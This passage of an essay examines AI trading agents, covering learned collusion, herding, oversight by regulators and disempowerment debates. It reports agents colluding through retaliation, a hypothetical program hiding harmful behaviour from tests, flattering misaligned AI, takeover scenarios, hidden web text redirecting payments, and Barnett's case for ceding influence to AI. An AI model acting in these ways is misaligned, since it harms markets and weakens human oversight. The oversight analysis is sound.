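Suppose heavy trading earns an average of £10 a round, cautious trading earns £8, and the program ignores future profits. Its estimate for heavy trading starts at the correct £10. Then random buyers push up the price, and the program loses £90 on a round of heavy trading. If each new result has a weight of α = 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £90, which is zero. The program now usually trades cautiously, so it rarely gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit of £110 would instead have raised the estimate to £20, but the program would have kept trading heavily, and ordinary results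 would have brought the estimate back towards £10.

Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. The results of heavy trades depend more on luck, so the programs abandon these trades too readily. Each program makes this mistake separately, and they all benefit because they all make it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to punishment, which they call "artificial intelligence".

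| | Punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arose | Little random trading, and many investors who respond to price but not to news | Much random trading, or few such investors |
| Response when one program trades heavily | Both trade heavily in the next round | None |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | More collusion | Almost none |
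| Effect of more competing programs | Less collusion, from four programs upwards | Less collusion |

Both kinds of collusion made the market worse for other people. As the programs colluded more, prices became less informative and moved further from the asset's value. Liquidity also fell, which in this model means that an extra random order left the market maker with a bigger unwanted position. The researchers measure how informative prices are by comparing the variation in the programs' orders with the variation in random orders. A cartel that trades three-quarters as much, as in the £11.20 example, cuts that measure by about 44 per cent.

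Collusion accounted for only a small part of other investors' direct losses. With little random trading, each program earned about 54 units of simulated money a round, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. But collusion had raised the programs' profits by only about a tenth, so these investors would have lost roughly 98 even if the programs had competed. Information was free in this market, whereas in a real one, higher profits might encourage traders to do more research, which would offset some of the damage to prices.

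Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret and usually wrongful agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say their programs had no agreement or intent. He has a good point about the biased programs, and Dou and colleagues accept that an influential earlier definition might exclude those programs. His objection is weaker for the programs that used punishment, since retaliation also holds many human cartels together. Other investors get the same worse price in either case. Brown's distinction matters more legally, because courts applying US competition law look for communication or shared intent, and this market had neither.

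Rules that limit each order, such as the Market Access Rule, wouldn't help either, because these programs collude by trading less, so every order would pass. To detect the collusion, a supervisor would have to estimate how much the programs would trade if they were competing, or run them in a test market and interfere with them as Dou and colleagues did. Limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make biased learning worse.

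### Would it happen in a live market?

The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. If a real trader received useful private news about an asset once a minute throughout the US trading day, 20 million rounds would take about two hundred years. The simulated market also never changed, whereas real firms replace their programs, hire new staff and face new rules.

Firms avoid some of this delay by training programs in simulated markets before using them. But a program trained alone against simulated rivals can't have developed a mutual punishment scheme with the programs it will meet. Two firms might still develop compatible strategies if they trained on similar data with similar software. Dou and colleagues didn't test this, although it is probably closer to how learned collusion would arise in practice than two programs learning together from scratch.

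Slow learning may also be a temporary obstacle. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes a 2026 study by Frick in which newer methods reached prices above the competitive level after much less training than standard Q-learning needs. There is also some evidence from real businesses. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* summarises research showing that margins rose gradually over a couple of years after many German petrol stations adopted pricing software. People who collude on petrol prices take about as long. But petrol stations can watch each other much more easily than traders can, because they display their prices on large signs.

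Competition should also make biased learning hard to sustain. A program that has wrongly abandoned heavy trading doesn't retaliate when someone else trades heavily, so a rival that spots the mistake can keep taking its profits. Firms that test their programs carefully have good reason to look for such mistakes. Collusion sustained by punishment is harder to break up, because a newcomer that trades heavily gets punished along with everyone else. The number of firms matters in both cases. Collusion shrank as Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs to nine. But six firms accounted for most of the London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured, so some real markets are concentrated enough to cause concern.

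Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They released it as a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and in July 2025 they were revising it for the American Economic Review. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, had already cited an earlier version as evidence that machines could cooperate in high-frequency trading without human involvement. This claim overstates the finding, because the study shows that programs can learn to collude under certain conditions but contains no data from any real market.

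### Runs and herds

Collusion among learning agents does a market a little harm every day. The agents could also all try to sell at once. In a European Central Bank bulletin, Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents decided whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund.

The decision is difficult because one investor's exit can hurt the others. Suppose 100 people have £100 each in a fund, and 50 of them withdraw. The fund needs £5,000 quickly, and a rushed sale brings in only 80p for every £1 of assets, so it has to sell assets worth £6,250. That leaves £3,750 for the other 50 people, or £75 each. Anyone who expects a rush is therefore better off joining it, even if the fund's investments are sound.

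The Q-learning agents withdrew their money even when the investments were strong. Agents based on large language models withdrew less often, but their behaviour was harder to predict. The Q-learning result may have a similar cause to biased learning. An agent that loses money in one round because others withdrew could become reluctant to stay invested, and would then seldom learn that staying usually pays. If so, the same habit could make an agent both cautious about trading and quick to withdraw. For supervisors, the language models' advantage is mixed, because a run is harder to prepare for when they don't know what triggers it.

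Agents that share a model can also share its mistakes. Suppose 100 wealth managers each misjudge the value of a share by about £1. If their errors are independent, they will mostly cancel out, and the average of the 100 valuations will be off by only about 10p. If all 100 rely on the same AI model, they will make the same error, and the average will still be off by £1. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent. The errors of agents trained on similar data may not be independent.

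Hall explains why firms might end up with similar models. He imagines a program called Val that estimates what assets are worth better than human analysts do. Investors move their money to Val and programs like it, competing human traders lose their funding, and in time everyone agrees on the best way to build such a program. Nobody then has a financial reason to pay for a different approach. This is the competitive step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, applied to the kind of judgement that has so far kept portfolio managers employed.

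Hall compares the result to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that nearly collapsed in 1998. Many banks and funds had been hiring mathematicians to make similar trades. The comparison supports his worry about similar strategies, but it also shows that people can herd without AI. Hall accepts that a market full of such programs might be as varied as today's, for instance if they used different data or planned over different periods. He thinks AI might even increase variety at first. He expects it to reduce variety eventually, but says this is an intuition.

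Hall's other imaginary program, Flo, predicts what other traders will do instead of what assets are worth. Flo might learn that it makes the most money when markets are unstable, which would give it an incentive to make a shock worse. Human traders can have the same incentive, but a person who plans to profit from a panic knows about the plan, while Flo's managers might see nothing unusual until the panic began. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem because Flo would behave well on ordinary days. Hall therefore wants stress tests that search for such hidden behaviour.

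### How much do learning agents trade now?

Learning programs already do a lot of forecasting but, as far as supervisors can tell, much less independent trading. Hall cites a survey by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, of firms that trade their own money. The firms made wide use of machine learning, but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression rather than neural networks. The programs used recent prices and the state of the order book, not information about companies. Most firms thought reinforcement learning was promising.

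A simple regression is technically a learned strategy, since data determine its numbers. But a person chose the inputs and can read the result, such as that the price tends to rise by a tenth of a penny when offers to buy outnumber offers to sell by two to one. Hall also understood that some firms used deep learning, which relies on large neural networks, to discover trading signals and then put those signals into ordinary, more predictable programs. This lets staff examine the signals before the firm trades on them.

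The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed financial firms about AI several times since 2019. In the survey published in November 2024, 75 per cent of firms used some form of AI, but only 2 per cent of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered banks and insurers as well as trading firms, so its figures aren't specific to trading. It also predates the most capable agents.

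Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She relied on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. Firms have some reason to describe their own use of AI as cautious, but they also have good commercial reasons to be careful with a program that could lose a fortune in minutes, as Knight Capital's did.

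There are exceptions. Dou and colleagues mention trading bots on large digital platforms, growing use by hedge funds, and an SEC-approved Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning to adjust how long an order must wait before it can trade. The Nasdaq system does learn, but its job is much narrower than deciding what to buy.

Limiting AI to research doesn't remove the risk of herding. If portfolio managers at fifty firms ask the same model to summarise the same earnings report, and all of them sell after reading its answer, the price falls just as it would if fifty AI agents had sold. Each manager would have made a decision and each fund would formally be under human control, so counting autonomous trading agents would not reveal this risk.

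### Can people supervise strategies they didn't choose?

In May 2024 Hall called his speech a thought experiment and said the risks he described came from possible future programs, not from anything he saw in the market. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that Breeden had written to Parliament's Treasury Committee rejecting its claim that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank was using simulations to examine whether AI agents might herd.

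The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, according to Breeden's June speech. The project puts agents based on language models into a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding. It is sensible to study this early, because designs are easier to change before firms depend on them. As with other simulations, the results will be limited because the Bank of England has to guess which agents firms will eventually use.

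Breeden also conceded in the speech that the rules may need to change. She said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. She was talking about payments as well as trading. Reuters treated the speech as a possible change of policy (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*), because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. A week earlier, Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, had made a similar admission in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), saying that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA should pay more attention to risks across the whole system.

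Breeden is right about human approval in fast markets. In May 2021, one faulty Citigroup system produced about 600 orders a second. A person who spent five seconds on each would need 50 minutes to check one second's orders. Even when there is time, approval can become a formality. In a separate accident at the bank in May 2022, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. But nobody approved each order in fast trading before programs could learn, either, and regulators have accepted that for many years. Removing human approval would be a much bigger change for slow decisions, such as which companies a pension fund should own, because a person still has time to reject them.

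People can supervise an agent without approving each action. They can choose its reward, decide what data it sees, test it against other agents, cap its positions and switch it off. Hall suggests going further by training agents on the regulators' rule book and testing whether they follow the rules for their own sake, not only when they might get caught. Breeden asks whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. A firm would have little reason to accept this voluntarily if it reduced profits, just as market makers couldn't decline to buy speed, so regulators would probably have to require it of everyone.

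Breeden also raises the possibility of automatic guardrails, similar to circuit breakers, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. These would work even if no one understood the agents' strategies, but they would not address collusion, because collusion does not cause a crash that would trigger them.

International work is at an earlier stage. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial regulators, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly.

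By November the warnings had become sharper. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and groups of agents that interact. It treats this mainly as a growing source of cyber and operational risk. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee also considered how markets might react if agents at different institutions responded to similar information. These warnings are about what could go wrong, and none identifies a market that learning agents have already destabilised.

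According to the report, AI is also linking financial institutions more closely because they use the same technologies and providers. This could make a kill switch less useful. When Tyler Capital lost its cables, it could leave the market safely because other firms stayed. If dozens of market makers used agents built on the same model and that model developed a fault, each firm would be right to switch its agents off, but together they would remove most of the offers from the order book, much as firms did on 6 May 2010.

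## Which lessons apply to handing other decisions to AI?

Regulators overseeing AI agents in share trading already have order records, compulsory limits and the power to halt the market. People who supervise AI elsewhere may have none of these, so the lessons of trading apply only where similar tools exist.

Suppose a dishwasher manufacturer spends £200 million a year on parts from 600 suppliers. It gives purchasing to AI agents, which forecast what the factory needs, negotiate prices, choose suppliers and place about 400 orders a day. The head of purchasing and a few staff remain, but most of the buyers leave.

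### What made trading governable?

A trading firm can measure its goal in money, so it can see in its accounts when a program is failing. Money works especially well as a measure because ordinary shares in the same company are identical, so the cheaper offer is better. Dishwasher pumps, however, differ in quality. Suppose a dishwasher maker buys 500,000 pumps a year at £4.00 each, and an AI agent finds a supplier that charges £3.60, saving £200,000 a year. If 3 per cent of the new pumps fail under guarantee instead of 1 per cent, and each repair costs £60, the 10,000 extra repairs cost £600,000. Managers could include expected repairs in the agent's objective, but someone would have to estimate them.

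Quick feedback lets staff correct a program before its errors grow. A market maker's program may make thousands of trades in a morning, so staff can often tell within a day that it is losing money. The dishwasher company will learn of a fault in its pumps only when customers' machines start to leak, perhaps two years later, after it has installed a million of them. But quick feedback can also mislead traders, since a strategy that earns a little every day and loses a fortune once in ten years looks excellent until it fails.

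Owners supervise more carefully when they bear the losses, as Knight Capital's owners did. The dishwasher company pays for repairs, so it has a reason to watch its agents, but it doesn't bear the loss when an agent wrongly drops a good supplier and people there lose their jobs. The problem is worse when a government makes decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple rule based on averaged incomes, not sophisticated AI, to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The government ended the scheme after about four years and in 2020 promised to refund about A$721 million.

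Exchanges also accept only a narrow set of actions. A program can place, change or cancel an order to buy or sell at a stated price and quantity, so simple software can check each message against a limit. A purchasing agent that negotiates by e-mail might promise a supplier exclusive business or reveal a confidential design, which no price check would catch. A company could restrict its agents to approved suppliers and a standard contract, and let them negotiate only the price, quantity and delivery date. But it would then lose some of the unusual deals that made free negotiation attractive.

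Share orders have to pass through brokers and trading venues, so regulators can impose limits and halts there. The dishwasher company can create a similar checkpoint by telling suppliers that an order is valid only if it has a number from the company's ordering system, and by setting spending limits in that system that the agents can't change. But this protects only one company, and nobody can pause the whole market in pumps.

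Complete records let investigators reconstruct events years later, as they did with Navinder Sarao's orders. AI agents might improve the records of purchasing, because human buyers settle many things by phone or over lunch. However, each company would keep its own records, so if several companies' agents together caused a shortage, no regulator would have the equivalent of an order book to examine.

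Finally, people can sometimes cancel trades, as the exchanges did on the evening of the flash crash. The dishwasher company can probably cancel yesterday's order for pumps, but it can't bring back a former supplier that has closed its factory and sold the machinery.

The table compares purchasing with two other activities that companies already automate to some degree.

| Feature | Online advertising | Purchasing | Hiring |
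|---|---|---|---|
| Objective in money | Mostly | Price, but quality only in part | Rarely |
| Quick feedback | Often within days | On price, but not on quality | Months or years |
| Losses fall on the owner | Mostly | Partly; suppliers and customers lose too | Partly; rejected applicants lose too |
| Narrow set of actions | Yes, a bid and an advertisement | Only if the company restricts them | Fairly narrow |
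| Compulsory gateway | Usually a large platform | The company's own system | The company's own system |
| Complete records | Held by platforms | Split between companies | Split between employers |
| Cancellation | Refunds only | Possible for recent orders | Seldom in time to help |

Online advertising is most like trading, since automated auctions can choose an advertisement while a web page loads. Hiring is much less like trading, and a hiring program could reject good applicants for years without its owner finding out.

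People sometimes provide feedback that a measured objective leaves out. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes an Amazon scheduling algorithm that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart. The schedules complied with company policy and improved some measures of efficiency. According to the paper, absences, safety incidents and protests followed, and Amazon eventually abandoned the system. This is an example of implicit alignment, because the company needed its workers to turn up. The dishwasher company's human buyers might likewise have noticed a blocked fire exit when they visited a supplier. An agent that compares prices and delivery dates won't account for it unless someone thinks to give it that information.

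### Does control of each algorithm mean control of the market?

Suppose ten dishwasher companies have perfect control of their AI purchasing agents and tell them to find the cheapest reliable pump. All ten agents choose the same supplier. Its main competitor can no longer sell the 2 million pumps a year it needs to stay open, so it closes. A flood then stops the remaining pump factory for three months, and all ten companies run out of pumps.

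Every agent did as its owner asked. One company could have paid an extra £200,000 a year to keep buying from the competitor, but its 500,000 pumps would not have been enough to save the factory. Four companies together could have saved it, but the other six would have had a safer supply without paying for it.

Human buyers can produce the same result. In 2011, floods in Thailand caused a worldwide shortage of hard drives because managers had concentrated so much of the industry there. Shortages like the pump shortage are therefore an old problem, though AI agents that use similar data and react quickly could make them more common.

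Controlling every algorithm is enough to control a market only if the algorithms' owners have compatible goals, or if someone can change the rules for all of them when their goals conflict. Stock exchanges and their regulators can often do this, but there may be no one who can do it for pumps. Controlling every algorithm also isn't always necessary, because a circuit breaker lets people stop a market without understanding any of the programs in it.

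Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street, has developed this point into a theory of catastrophe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

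Critch then imagines a "production web" of companies that automate management, engineering and eventually almost everything else. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another. People enjoy cheap goods, while regulators struggle to follow what is happening. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and production gradually uses up the land, water and air that people need.

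Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. Banks may fall behind or automate themselves. The ending barely changes because companies face the same competitive pressure each time. He therefore recommends reducing that pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact, as well as improving individual AI systems. He expects that fixing or shutting down one system or company at a time won't be enough.

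The speed race is a good small-scale example of such a process. If one of the six firms that dominated the London races had left, its rivals would have kept racing. An exchange could end the race by changing how it matches orders, which is the kind of remedy Critch has in mind.

Critch's larger story depends on companies quickly adopting whatever is most efficient. A reviewer of his essay objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist. Trading gives some support to both sides, since market makers had to automate or leave, while long-term investors could ignore the race. Critch also doesn't explain why shareholders, who need air and water like everyone else, would let their companies keep expanding production until both ran out. Each shareholder might expect the others to continue anyway, but a few large shareholders or governments could agree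 to stop more easily than millions of small shareholders could.

### Does an unintended event mean that people have lost control?

Suppose a false rumour about a pump shortage spreads online and the ten companies' agents all order three months of extra stock. The price of a pump doubles in two days. Nobody wanted this, and it might seem that people had lost control of the market.

Shoppers did much the same with toilet paper in March 2020, without software. An unintended event is evidence of lost control only if people had more control before they used agents, the agents caused the change, and people then couldn't stop the event or prevent another one. If the heads of purchasing cancel the extra orders within a week and cap future ones, they are still in control despite the accident.

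Keeping a person involved doesn't necessarily prevent disaster. Critch imagines a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically if it detects an attack. In another, people read the system's output but have public instructions to retaliate, so they have no real decision to make. A false alarm leads to a catastrophic war in both versions.

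People can also lose control without a dramatic event. Suppose the dishwasher company decides after five years that its agents have chosen poor suppliers, and tries to return purchasing to people. Its old buyers have retired, and many suppliers no longer employ anyone who can negotiate with a person. The company can't switch back at a cost it can bear, even though prices haven't jumped and the factory hasn't stopped. This would be much better evidence for the precursor reading than a two-day spike in prices.

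### Who would the machines serve?

Tom Davidson, who researches risks from advanced AI, doubts that AI would gradually disempower everyone unless it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what people wanted. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power.

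Davidson's economic argument is that when machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the income from capital still goes to its human owners. AI advisers could invest that income for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. Owners would also be the main customers for books, films and ideas, which would help people keep their influence over culture. In the dishwasher company, the buyers lose their influence when the agents arrive, but the shareholders still receive the profits. Davidson accepts that this could concentrate wealth severely.

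He also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful AI advisers. The advisers would warn them, and such a small group should be able to cooperate. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He thinks the process would be slow enough for people to study it and respond as it developed.

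Kulveit replied to Davidson that the danger remains even if AI systems do what their developers want and resolve conflicts between those aims tolerably well. He expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In the Middle Ages, the king had considerable say over customs duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much they collect or how the government spends it.

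The dishwasher company's agents raise the same question on a small scale. Suppose the head of purchasing wants to keep a local supplier that costs £50,000 a year more, and the agents refuse because company policy requires the lowest price. The head has lost influence to the board, which wrote the policy. If the board then relies on an AI system to draft the policy, judge how well it works and recommend changes, the directors may approve decisions they no longer know enough to question. The shareholders' own AI advisers may recommend re-electing them. People would still hold every formal position, but it would be hard to say which of them is the principal in practice.

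Davidson asked why the people at the top wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter pointed out that English kings didn't lose their powers smoothly or subtly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders than a slow drift. It weakens Kulveit's example, but not his distinction between holding a title and making decisions.

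A co-author of the disempowerment paper gave Davidson a different reply. If safe AI performs much worse than unsafe AI, competition may stop people from using it even after researchers learn how to build it. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and AI takes over afterwards. Each such bargain would pressure other leaders to make one too.

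Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the theory and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned. People who use them gain an advantage over others, even though most of what the systems produce serves no human purpose. Culture adapts to justify this, and customers come to prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. He thinks this is coherent but unlikely to happen on such a large scale.

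The trading record so far favours Davidson, because owners and lawmakers kept the power to redirect their machines and sometimes used it. But trading can't really test Kulveit's claim, because judges, regulators, directors and journalists still understood the world mostly without AI when programs took over order books, and they could act as an outside check. That check would be weaker if they all came to depend on similar AI systems. The lessons from trading may therefore not apply to a society that automates those institutions too.

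The dispute also concerns how secure ownership would be. Kulveit argues that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live entirely on investments or benefits need that state to stay on their side. Davidson replies that people already depend completely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. The state also currently needs people's work.

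### Will ordinary controls or public resistance be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of AI much as they have kept control of earlier technologies. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit much from a new technology. Meanwhile, companies can audit and monitor AI systems and limit each system's access to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They also doubt that competition will generally reward firms for giving up this control, because poorly controlled systems are bad for business.

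Trading gives a good deal of support to preset limits, staged launches and kill switches. These are ordinary engineering controls, and they work without anyone solving the general problem of aligning AI. Self-driving cars are another encouraging example, because carelessness was expensive for two of the companies developing them. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after a serious accident.

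However, self-interest mainly leads firms to keep the controls that protect their own money. The dishwasher company will want to stop an agent from ordering a million pumps by mistake, but it has little reason to pay to keep a spare supplier in business for its rivals. Controls on whole industries usually have to come from governments, and in trading many of them came only after an accident.

Purchasing agents could also spread faster than high-frequency trading did, because a company might rent them by the month, whereas a trading firm had to buy servers beside the exchange and lease fast links between cities. Contracts, legal worries and staff habits would still slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but probably not for decades.

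Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives another reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. He argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain many feedback loops that worsen disempowerment and none that slow it. He thinks these scenarios treat people as passive, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. His examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 to seek protection from AI.

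Jedlička expects countries to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ. Fear of a coming AI breakthrough might be enough to cause an upheaval that redirects or stops the technology. He calls this a "social singularity" and argues that it could happen before any technological one.

The history of trading supports him on differences between countries, since China restricts fast trading much more directly than the United States does, but it supports him much less on resistance. Floor traders disliked losing their jobs, but they were a small and well-paid group, and the public had little reason to defend them. The speed race costs each investor too little to provoke protests. The dishwasher company might replace a dozen buyers with equally little protest. Resistance is most likely when a change harms many people at once and they know what caused it, so a long series of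 small changes could avoid it.

Even the Luddites are a mixed example, since Jedlička acknowledges such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. He also concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique is a strong objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it doesn't show whether resistance would come early enough or succeed.

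### Would a peaceful loss of influence be bad?

Most of this debate assumes that people should want to keep their influence. Matthew Barnett questioned this in January 2025, in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He compared people with the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who lost relative power as the economy grew. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He argued that people could likewise trade peacefully with AI systems that had different goals, and both sides could benefit.

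Barnett added that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. If they can have experiences or preferences that matter, an impartial observer has no obvious reason to care only about biological minds. Parents usually think it is good when their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and Barnett thinks people could view AI similarly, provided the change is peaceful and lawful.

Ian Turner asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could still own land, businesses and investments, and live off them as retirees do. Turner also doubted that human law could bind much more intelligent machines, since chimpanzees could not have used a legal system to keep people out of their forests. Barnett replied that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society but doesn't live in constant fear, because the law protects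 them.

Turner's last objection was that AI systems would probably earn higher returns on capital than people, and would eventually own all of it. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of the world's wealth and it grows by 5 per cent a year, while AI systems start with 10 per cent and theirs grows by 10 per cent a year. The AI systems catch up after about 47 years. By then people's share has dropped to half, but they are about ten times richer than at the start.

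This example supports both sides. People can become much richer while losing relative influence, as Barnett says. But their share of total wealth keeps shrinking, and if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, people who are ten times richer may not be able to buy much more of either. They would also have less and less power to defend the laws that protect their wealth. Aristocracies don't always decline comfortably. Russia's aristocrats lost their property in the revolution of 1917, and many lost their lives.

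Today's trading programs own nothing, and nobody has shown that they have interests of their own, so any power that people lose in markets mostly passes to other people. Barnett's argument still helps judge the purchasing case. If agents save the dishwasher company money and customers get cheaper machines, the buyers' loss of influence doesn't by itself show that the change was bad. The change would be much worse if nobody could reverse it after the benefits disappeared.

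### Do trading firms offer a model for governing AI?

Harré presents trading firms as a successful example of governing AI. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without exhausting them. She found that lasting arrangements tend to include monitoring, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and several levels of organisation. Harré sees the same features in trading, where firms, exchanges and regulators each have their own controls.

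Harré illustrates escalating penalties with a prisoner's dilemma in which betraying the other player always saves one year in jail. Suppose the rules add 0.4 years for each earlier betrayal. After three betrayals, a fourth would add 1.2 years, more than the year it saves. Harré compares circuit breakers and position limits with penalties of this kind, but the comparison is weak. A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone and doesn't become harsher for a trader who keeps causing trouble. Escalating penalties also require someone to identify an offender, and there may not be one in a cascade of stop-loss orders.

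Harré also claims that firms with open internal oversight have fewer flash crashes. He supports this by quoting a legal article that proposes closer supervision of the largest high-frequency traders, but a policy proposal isn't evidence about crashes. A flash crash also happens to a market, not a firm, so it isn't clear how anyone would count crashes by firm.

His point about several levels of control is much better. Citigroup's own limits stopped most of its mistaken order in 2022, and exchanges and regulators can act when a firm's limits fail. The dishwasher company could copy much of this by letting its agents buy only screws and packaging for the first six months, capping what they can commit in a day, and rehearsing a failure as Tyler Capital did.

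A kill switch would be harder to copy. A market maker that switches off its program stops earning money, but it can usually wait safely until staff find the fault. If the dishwasher company switches off its agents with only nine days' supply of pumps, the factory stops when the pumps run out. The company therefore needs people who can take over and who practice regularly. That costs money every year, so the company will be tempted to cut it if the agents work well.

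The agents' design can also limit the damage they do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, recommend separating tasks that one trading agent might otherwise combine. One part of the system gathers information, and another decides what to buy but can't change its own limits. A third part uses fixed rules to check each order before sending it, and a fourth independently keeps the records. In the dishwasher company, an agent reading a supplier's website might find hidden text telling it to pay a different bank account. The fixed check would reject the payment because the account wasn't on the approved list. Zhu and Cai present this as a sensible design, but they haven't shown that it prevents accidents.

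Another lesson is that existing rules may not cover new agents. The US Federal Reserve revised its guidance on banks' models in 2026, but the revised definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore can't cite the guidance as approval of its AI trading agent, although other duties to manage risk may still apply.

### Who can say no, and how quickly?

Companies often reassure the public that there is a "human in the loop". Zhu and Cai want a stricter standard, under which oversight requires "an actual decision right and response window". This means that a particular person can reject or stop something and has time to do so before it is too late.

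The dishwasher company can work out whether its oversight meets this standard. Suppose it can cancel a contract with a new supplier without charge for 14 days. The head of purchasing hears about the contract after one day, takes three days to check the supplier and needs one more day to cancel, for a total of five days. But if an agent accepts a price that is open for only an hour, she has no chance to intervene, even if her job gives her the authority to do so.

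She also can't check every order, because reviewing 400 a day at ten minutes each would take her 67 hours. She might review only the contracts worth more than £100,000, perhaps six a week, and rely on preset limits for the rest. Under the standard, the company has to acknowledge which decisions a person can stop and which depend only on rules that people wrote beforehand.

The same test applies to trading. Knight would have lost about $50 million in the five minutes a manager might have needed to understand the problem. At Citigroup, the trader had the right to stop the order and enough time to read the warnings, but dismissed them at once. A person therefore needs not only the right to stop a decision and enough time to respond, but also information worth reading and a reason to read it.

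Companies could check whether their reviewers pay attention. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to the scans that security staff examine. The dishwasher company could occasionally give its head of purchasing a contract with an obvious fault and record whether she rejects it. It could also count how often she rejects real contracts. If she has approved 2,000 in a row, the agents may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading.

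Rejecting a contract also shouldn't damage her career. If the board judges her only on this year's savings, she will hesitate to reject a cheap supplier over a risk that may take three years to appear. A trading firm can partly solve this problem by letting risk staff stop a program when their pay doesn't depend on its profits, and other companies could do the same.

A reviewer, however good, has authority over only their own company's agents. When ten companies are about to rely on a single pump factory, each head of purchasing can reject her own company's contract, but none can require the other nine companies to keep a second supplier in business. In share trading, exchanges and regulators have some powers over the whole market. For most other decisions that companies might give to AI, a government would first have to decide who should have such powers and what information they would need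 to use them in time.
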